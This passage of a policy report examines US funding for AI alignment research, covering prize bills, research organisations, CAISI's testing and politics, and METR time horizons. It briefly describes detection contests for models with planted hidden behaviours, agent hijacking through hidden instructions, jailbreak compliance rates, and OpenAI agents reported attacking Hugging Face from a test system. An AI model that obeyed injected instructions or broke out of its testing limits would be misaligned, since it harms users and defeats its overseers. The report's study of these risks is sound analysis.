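All four prize proposals rely on an existing law that lets federal agencies hold prize competitions. Agencies have run hundreds of these competitions over the past 15 years, according to the sponsors of the Grand Challenges bill. A new prize law is therefore useful mainly if it provides money or requires an agency to act. S. 3336 would require an agency to act and authorize some money, while the prize section of S. 3952 would do neither.

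The existing law is also why the eligibility rules in the table are identical. Under those rules, a foreign doctoral student at an American university couldn't win a prize as an individual.

### How far the bills have got

The narrower bills have made little progress. On 1 September 2026, PolicySoup still listed both Hassan and Banks's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* and Kiley's bill as in committee. The American Institute of Physics's page on the *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists no action since the bill's introduction on 9 February. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, did not advance in either chamber.

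Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte told an audience that day that the pieces could be combined in time for a December vote.

The prize programme may have been dropped in the split. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) lists the bills the House Science Committee approved on 25 June, and none is a prize bill. The committee voted 29–0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law. Under the draft, this shared computing service would include testing tools and a software interface to AI models. These would help alignment researchers, though the interface might not give them access to a model's internals. The committee also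 approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law.

Bills still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. Supporters of research funding may therefore find more allies when they try again.

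### When prizes work

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are a good example of a successful prize. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of desert fastest. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles, and no one won the prize. In 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million. The contest was easy to judge because anyone could tell whether a vehicle had finished.

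The prize money alone often isn't enough to persuade a team to enter. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for $10 million, and there is a 50% chance that anyone meets the target. Each team has a 5% chance of winning, so its expected prize is $0.5 million. A team that must spend $2 million will stay out unless it expects at least $1.5 million in other benefits. If teams care only about their average return, each will enter when

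*pV*/*n* + *b* ≥ *c*,

where *p* is the chance that anyone succeeds, *V* is the prize, *n* is the number of teams, *b* is the value of any other benefits and *c* is the cost of taking part.

If the prize were the only benefit to the teams, the government would need to offer $40 million to attract all ten. A $10 million prize would attract only two, even on the generous assumption that two teams would be as likely as ten to produce a winner. S. 3336 would provide less. If Homeland Security split the $10 million equally between two contests and spent nothing on administration, each of ten teams would have expected winnings of $250,000.

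The other benefits of entering were large for driverless-vehicle teams, because a good entry could impress sponsors and future employers. In alignment, the frontier companies have the most to gain. Their costs are low because they already own the models and computing power, and they can sell a more reliable product afterwards. They might also win a prize for work they had already planned. A university team trying to explain how models work in general has higher costs and little to sell. A simple prize is therefore least attractive to such teams, which are also the ones that most need public money.

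Paying finalists in advance can fix much of this. Suppose the government asks for short, cheap proposals, picks three teams, gives each $1 million and keeps the other $7 million for the winner. If the chance that someone succeeds is still 50%, each finalist expects about $1.17 million from the final prize. The advance raises that to $2.17 million, just enough to cover the $2 million cost. But the government then has to choose promising teams early, as it would with a grant, and it loses the advances if they all fail.

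DARPA used this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. It gave each of seven finalists $2 million before the last round and offered $8.5 million more to the top three. The teams built AI systems that searched software for flaws and repaired them. DARPA had planted many of the flaws, so it could score the results objectively. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

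An alignment contest could work in a similar way. The organisers might prepare 20 models and toss a coin for each to decide whether to train a hidden behaviour into it. Teams would then have a fixed amount of time and computing to identify which models had one. A team that guessed would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. The judges could also require winners to describe each hidden behaviour, which would make it even harder to win by guessing.

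That contest would test detection, but a prize for a better theory of how models form goals would have no comparably clear way to determine a winner. S. 3336 would allow a phase for "unique basic research", but the judges would be choosing the work they liked best, so a grant seems more suitable for that research.

The Great American AI Act draft proposes a sensible test of whether prizes are worth having. It would direct the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study whether existing prize programmes produced technology that grants or contracts would not have. A second study would cover the new AI prizes, with a report due 42 months after enactment. The programme would expire after five years, leaving Congress only 18 months to act on the findings.

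### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation is a time-limited non-profit team that builds one tool, dataset or method for others to use. It takes on useful projects that are too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Its founders agree on a product and milestones with their funders, then hire full-time scientists and engineers, often for about five years. The staff don't have to finish doctorates or publish regularly. When the project ends, the team can close, hand the product to another institution or look for permanent support.

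The Lean Focused Research Organization, founded in 2023, shows how this can work. It maintains Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Many people benefit from better documentation and faster software, but a professor would get little academic credit for providing them. Such tools are also useful for the verified software that ARIA now supports.

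*The Launch Sequence* (2025), the Institute for Progress's collection of proposals on AI for science and security, includes proposals for focused research organisations. One of them, the Great Refactor, would spend about $100 million using AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. That could be good value at about a dollar a line. The project would make software harder to break into, including for an AI agent that had escaped its limits, but it wouldn't count as spending on alignment research because it would not improve the agent's behaviour.

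A better project for alignment would be a public library of models with known hidden behaviours. The team would train models of several sizes, save copies at many points during training and publish everything needed to study them. Researchers could use the library to find out when a behaviour appeared and whether their methods detected it.

Such an organisation would cost far more than an average grant. A staff of 25 at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $37.5 million over five years, before computing costs. That is almost four times the authorization in S. 3336. The product could also go out of date, the risk that led ARIA to cancel its £18 million grant. A funder should therefore be able to stop or redirect the work at each milestone, even though the staff would find that unsettling.

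Two 2025 memos from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit policy group, rely more on existing agencies. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends funding research, setting up agreements between agencies and AI companies, and favouring interpretable models in federal purchasing. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, by IAPS staff, calls for a federal effort on assurance, meaning methods for showing that an AI system is reliable and secure enough for its intended use.

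A purchasing preference would give companies a commercial reason to pay for interpretability research. In the public-good example at the start, it would increase *v*, the value of the research to the firm that does it. It could also require little direct government spending on research. But officials would need a way to tell whether a product was interpretable. Without one, companies might compete to produce the most convincing explanations, as DARPA's experience with Explainable AI suggests. The government would need to fund work on measuring interpretability before it could use the preference well.

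### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist, made the most ambitious proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the government to spend "several billion dollars" on a joint project with the leading AI companies, overseen by officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. It would have five functions:

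- bring the companies' leaders together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
- build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to cooperate on alignment research, and require them to train and test risky models in those centres;
- let academics and other outside scientists study the internals of large models;
- provide computing on which the government could train models for its own use.

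Hammond sorted research into three levels of risk. Ordinary commercial work could continue freely. Companies developing somewhat stronger models would have to disclose their plans, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private. Only the government's centres could host the most dangerous experiments, including very large training runs. The threshold for such runs might be based on computing power, and officials could lower it if someone found a more efficient way to train models.

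He argued that if the government used the data centres to train models larger than any company could yet afford to build, researchers would see dangerous abilities years before they reached the market. They could also train some models to misbehave, which he considered too risky for a private company. He compared the $24 billion cost of the original Manhattan Project, in 2023 dollars, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4.

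That comparison now looks dated, because companies spend so much on AI that several billion dollars probably wouldn't put a government project years ahead of them. Hammond's case for secure testing has held up better. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own testing system, and a centre with no outside connection should have blocked that route. The agents could still have misbehaved inside the centre, but researchers would want to study that behaviour.

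Hammond's proposal for outside access to models would also be useful on its own. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of a neuron's behaviour. Hammond concluded that interpretability needed much more labour and computing power. The government could provide both without training a model larger than any company's.

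The power to compel companies is the hardest part to reproduce. Congress can attach conditions to grants fairly easily, but it would need a far-reaching new law to force companies to share confidential plans or move their training runs. A voluntary programme would be easier to start, but a company could then withhold the model that most needed study.

### How the Genesis Mission was assembled

The Genesis Mission shows how the federal government can build a large AI programme without creating an agency first. The president launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department was to combine its national laboratories' computers and scientific data with AI models, and to choose difficult problems for researchers to work on. Other agencies and companies could then contribute money, data or equipment.

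The result is far larger than anything in the bills described above. More than 15 agencies take part, and the commitment exceeds $5 billion. Officials selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate of at most 5.6%, slightly lower than the Alignment Project's.

At least part of the $5 billion may replace other research funding instead of adding to it. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. The programme could still attract scientists from fields that are losing money, including some who would otherwise have worked on safety.

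The mission's purpose is scientific discovery, and none of its headline figures includes a separate sum for alignment. Some projects may still produce methods relevant to alignment, especially if they use AI agents to run experiments and then have to check the results. That possibility doesn't justify counting any of the $5 billion as alignment funding.

The administration could change this fairly cheaply by adding the reliability of AI agents to the mission's list of problems and reserving 1% of the money for it. That would provide at least $50 million, five times the total in S. 3336. The national laboratories already have large computers, strong security and scientists who can judge whether an agent's results are correct. But an alignment team would work inside a programme whose leaders want discoveries quickly, so it would need a protected budget and permission to publish unwelcome findings.

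### Objections to a large programme

A sudden increase in funding could exceed what the available qualified researchers could use. At the Alignment Project's average grant of about $600,000, a $1 billion programme would have to fund nearly 1,700 projects, about twice the number of teams that applied to the British fund. An American programme that had to spend that much within a year would probably accept many weak proposals or relabel existing work as alignment research.

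Hammond expected much interpretability work to be labour-intensive, so a programme could train people while they did the research. The field also has some unused capacity today. UK AISI turned down 41 shortlisted applicants, and funding them all at the average grant size would have taken about £18 million. Not all of them deserved funding, but this suggests the field could quickly use tens of millions of dollars more. Larger sums could go first to computing, training and shared tools, then to more research teams as people became available. Congress could help by allowing agencies to spend the money over several years.

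A national project also risks committing the field to one set of ideas. Its leaders would control most of the money and computing power, so young researchers would have good reason to choose the methods those leaders preferred. The risk would be especially high in Hammond's project, because the participating companies and officials would agree on a shared research roadmap.

As a partial safeguard, he proposed giving independent groups such as Redwood Research significant influence over the agenda, or possibly having them run the project. He was also open to DARPA-style programmes, competitions and focused research organisations. It would be safer still to divide the money among agencies and let NSF fund work that the main project had rejected. That would cause some duplication, but repeated experiments are often useful in a field where researchers disagree about what their measurements show.

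The most serious objection is that such a programme could speed up the development of dangerous models. Hammond wanted the government to build systems beyond the commercial frontier. He accepted that this risked creating a superintelligence by accident, but argued that it was better to discover the danger under controlled conditions. If alignment proved extremely hard, he thought, either humanity was doomed anyway or the project would provide the evidence for shutting such research down.

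That reply overlooks a likely middle outcome, in which the project produces a powerful model without settling whether it is safe. Rival companies or governments could then hurry to copy it. Even if the weights stayed secret, competitors would learn where to invest once they heard that the method worked. Evidence of danger might also fail to stop anyone, because officials would have spent billions of dollars on the project and would hesitate to give up its benefits.

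The objection applies much less to research on existing models. A library of models with planted behaviours, or a contest to detect them, would not require the government to build a system more capable than those companies already have. Some methods might still make commercial products more useful, but the direct contribution to the race would be much smaller. Congress could exclude training runs beyond the existing frontier from funding. The research would then depend on access to companies' models, and none of the prize or grant provisions in these bills would require companies to provide it.

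## The federal centre that tests frontier models

The government already has some of the access that alignment researchers lack. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examines unreleased models that leading American companies provide voluntarily. In 2026 the centre lost two directors, largely stopped publishing its findings and came under closer White House control. Its annual appropriation stayed at $10 million.

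### Two renamings

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its original task was to evaluate advanced models and promote safe practice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) announced that the centre would become industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

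Officials said that dropping "safety" from the name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, but much of the work continued. MeriTalk reports that at a hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte said the centre had performed many of the same functions under both administrations. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same hearing that CAISI should concentrate on standards because that is what NIST does well. Writing a standard can take years of negotiation with industry, whereas testers may have only days with a model before its launch.

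The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre a broader job than Kratsios described. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, in partnership with the developers, and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems. For Chinese frontier models, it was to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. The plan also calls this "alignment", in the sense of agreement with propaganda rather than with what users intend.

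The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026. By then, President Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes. Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

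### How a test happens

CAISI can't order a company to hand over a model. A test of an unreleased American model therefore depends on the company's cooperation from start to finish:

1. The company signs a voluntary agreement with the centre. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, giving the centre access to major new models before and after release.
2. The company provides the model, sometimes in several versions. Anthropic has given government testers versions ranging from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them switched on. By comparing these, testers can separate what the model is able to do from what the safeguards prevent.
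3. CAISI's staff look for dangerous abilities, including offensive hacking and help with developing weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. They can ask other agencies for expertise that a company doesn't have.
4. CAISI gives its findings to the company and can share them with other parts of the government. The company normally decides whether to fix a flaw or delay the launch. The public learns the result only if the centre or the company publishes it.

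In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. The testers found two security flaws that an attacker could combine to take over the agent's session, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and it described the episode publicly that September.

OpenAI had good reason to fix those flaws, because customers won't trust an agent that strangers can take over. The arrangement is weaker when acting on a finding would mean an expensive delay. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor other federal officials have any legal duty to act on what the centre finds.

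### The DeepSeek assessment

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. On 30 September 2025 it published an assessment comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies.

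The tests covered several quite different questions:

- **Ability.** On software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Testers gave an agent an ordinary task and hid hostile instructions in the material it had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation they sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.
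- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The hijacking test is the closest to alignment research, because it measures whether an agent keeps to its user's task when someone else tries to redirect it. The jailbreaking gap between 94% and 8% is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from filters and not from the models' training. A company that runs its own model can add filters to the service, but a downloaded model has only its built-in safeguards.

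The choice of questions was also political. Lutnick presented the findings as proof of American dominance in AI, and the Action Plan had asked CAISI to test for Chinese propaganda but not to run similar tests for political bias in American models. This political choice doesn't make the results wrong, and CAISI published its methods with them. Anyone with enough computing power could download the DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests.

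### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House asked him to resign four days later. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over that month.

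In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on model testing. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It calls for companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* explains.

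Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though the centre kept testing models internally. Some people in the administration objected because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI also lobbied for the centre and asked for it to have more resources. Its support is useful evidence that the testers are competent, but OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it knows CAISI's staff and national-security officials might be more willing to delay its releases.

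There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals choose a model and decide what to use it for. The case for secrecy is much weaker for a count of propaganda in a Chinese model, or for a summary that leaves out the attack methods.

CAISI had little influence on the most important decision of that summer, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos only days before, but Transformer describes the outcome as the result of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Commerce Department officials formally made the decision, so it was mostly CAISI's own department that ignored the centre.

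Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The department gave no reason and said it would announce a new director in the coming weeks, according to Quartz (2026). The department told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime.

Despite the halt on publication, CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks during their tests. Officials may have allowed this exception because the model was Chinese or because the British were involved.

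On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models. They argued that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable after a decision nobody could examine. The White House had met its deadline for drawing up a voluntary testing framework but hadn't published its contents.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick ten days later. Khanna (2026) asked why the White House had removed the centre's directors, why the company agreements had vanished from its website, and why the centre could no longer publish assessments. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped including propaganda results in its evaluations of Chinese models, although the Action Plan had called for that research. He set a deadline of 1 September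 for an answer (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026).

The White House has kept the testing framework private. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In a letter sent around the end of October, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

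### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, White House control began around April, well before the order to stop publishing.

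The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, describes a less formal arrangement. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts probably describe the same change, but both rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether anyone has written down who is now in charge. The centre still had no permanent director.

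Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. The administration wants American companies to lead the world in AI, so it would not welcome a report that a popular American model is unsafe. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan experts to make these judgements. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that treating model safety as a national-security matter encourages secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

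Others think the centre could gain prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports their view. CAISI's results had little effect when its officials worked outside the small group making decisions, and an official who reports directly to the White House has a better chance of being heard. Independence inside the Commerce Department had also given the centre less protection than critics may suppose, since it did not save Burns's job or stop Cairncross from ending the publications.

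The two effects could easily happen together. Private advice can influence a president without giving the public any way to check a company's claims. So far there is better evidence for the loss than for the gain, because the centre has stopped publishing but neither its budget nor its formal powers have grown. The optimistic reading would be more convincing if the White House asked Congress for more money for CAISI and let it publish again.

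### The budget

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call describes the 2026 appropriation as "up to" $10 million, so the centre may have received slightly less that year. The $55 million that some accounts attribute to CAISI appears to cover NIST's wider work on AI.

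The centre can spend more than its appropriation in 2026. Transformer estimates that it has about $15 million to spend, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for new technology. The loan is temporary, so it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

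A procedural rule explains much of the gap between what these members want and what they approved. It limits how much a bill can authorize to an amount set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress could still appropriate only $10 million.

The table shows roughly how many people each budget could pay for. The figures are based on a cost of $300,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, and on the centre spending two-thirds of its money on staff and the rest on computing and other costs.

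| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Current appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the need | 222 |

Even $100 million is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But it is a large sum for CAISI, which has never spent even a quarter of that and would probably need several years to find 200 suitable people.

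In mid-September, the House had still not voted on the bill, and ten representatives from both parties, including Obernolte, asked their leaders to take up AI oversight legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House was about to recess until after the midterm elections.

### The comparison with Britain

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, but sources disagree about the ratio. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. Most of the disagreement seems to come from whether CAISI's budget is counted as $10 million, its regular appropriation, or $15 million, which includes the loan. Both ratios then imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

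The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. Some of its money goes to research grants and other work outside model testing, so the gap in spending on tests alone is probably smaller than the gap in total funding.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI has had more influence, but the companies chose what to include. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, or passed them only to other agencies.

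UK AISI is also still publishing, so the American public has learned about the abilities of an American model from a foreign government. On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in just over five hours. The institute warned that the models could probably do more than it had described.

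The British case complicates both sides' arguments about CAISI's independence. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. This shows that a testing body can work closely with political leaders and security agencies and still publish. UK AISI's experience also does not support the idea that a testing body must be secretive to have influence. CAISI's publications stopped on instructions from the White House.

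UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. It depends on companies' cooperation, which it has kept partly by offering them expertise and useful results. Legal authority therefore can't explain why it has done better than CAISI. Money, stable leadership and political support probably matter more for now, although they might not be enough if a company decided to withhold a dangerous model from testing.

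### What more money would buy

More money would help CAISI most with work that needs nobody's permission. It could test every important open-weight model instead of a few, repeat tests when developers release new versions, and build private benchmarks that companies can't train on. With more computing power, it could also run longer tests of agents. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the $20 million in H.R. 9363 could let the centre do something similar to its present work, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

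More money alone wouldn't give CAISI earlier access to closed models, or let it delay a release or publish over the White House's objections. A bigger team might make companies more willing to cooperate, because it could find flaws they had missed, but they could still limit what it saw. If CAISI tested ten times as many models and published none of the results, the government might make better decisions, but outside researchers and customers would learn almost nothing from the extra tests.

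H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a basis in law, which would make it harder for a new administration to abolish or redirect the centre and might make scientists more willing to join. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or defence departments. The Energy Department has powerful computers and national-security experts, while the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. But a move would take up staff time, and a defence agency might publish even less.

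Recruitment may be the hardest problem. Kratsios told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The highest ordinary federal salaries are a little below $200,000, and leading AI companies pay many researchers several times that. A bigger budget can create more jobs at federal pay without making them more attractive. H.R. 9363 also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing that limit, then withdrew the amendment because he didn't know what the right number was.

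Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. People may accept lower pay for two years if the work is interesting and they can return to industry afterwards. But a tester who expects to go back to an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it. CAISI would need rules to keep testers from evaluating the models of their former and likely future employers, which is difficult when only a handful of companies build frontier models.

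Those companies also employ many of the best candidates, and Burns's removal gave them a reason to stay. He had left Anthropic for a government job and lost it within days, apparently in part because he had worked there. Higher salaries might persuade some people to take that risk, but Congress could reduce it by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the president to state a reason for any dismissal.

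## How evaluations track the frontier and where they stop working

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. They argued that officials lacked the detailed, timely information they needed to govern the technology, and that companies could exploit this gap to deploy products that harmed other people. Governments would run the central programme and pay outside researchers for parts of it through grants or partnerships.

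*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when AI systems are close to automating AI research, early enough to restrain further development. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware, but concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities.

This kind of monitoring needs a scale that gives meaningful scores to both this year's and next year's models. The best-known attempt is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published time horizons since March 2025.

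### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a program to score each result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
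3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, as in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. If *t* is the length of a task, *p* is the agent's chance of completing it and *h* is its 50% time horizon, then

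ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by *β*, the slope, each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, both sides are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length is drawn through those two points, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. The curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks, 43% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on 16-hour tasks.

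*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon would always be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. The figures probably differ because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

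A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. The people who set the times had little background knowledge of the tasks, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who already knows the project. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be more useful for deciding whether to trust an agent with something important. METR says measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

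### Whether the scale means what it seems to mean

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated that relationship from the data and found that difficulty was almost flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

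They didn't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their own estimates of each model's underlying ability, once rescaled, matched METR's time horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models well, even though multiplying the time horizon by a given factor represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

A harder problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

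| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and he finds that the gap is widening. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's four numbers partly supports him. The 50% horizon was roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far below the 16-hour limit of METR's own scale, which models had reached by May. But it more than doubled in those seven months, while the 80% horizon only rose from about 13 minutes to 16.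 These calculations are rough because each curve is based on two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capability index. A government that relied only on benchmark horizons would probably overestimate how much work AI could take over now, but it would be less wrong about the direction and speed of change.

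### Running out of hard tasks

In January, METR (2026) expanded its original set of 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others would take. The choice of tasks greatly affects the measured horizons. On the new set, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes (95% confidence interval 170 to 729) and GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

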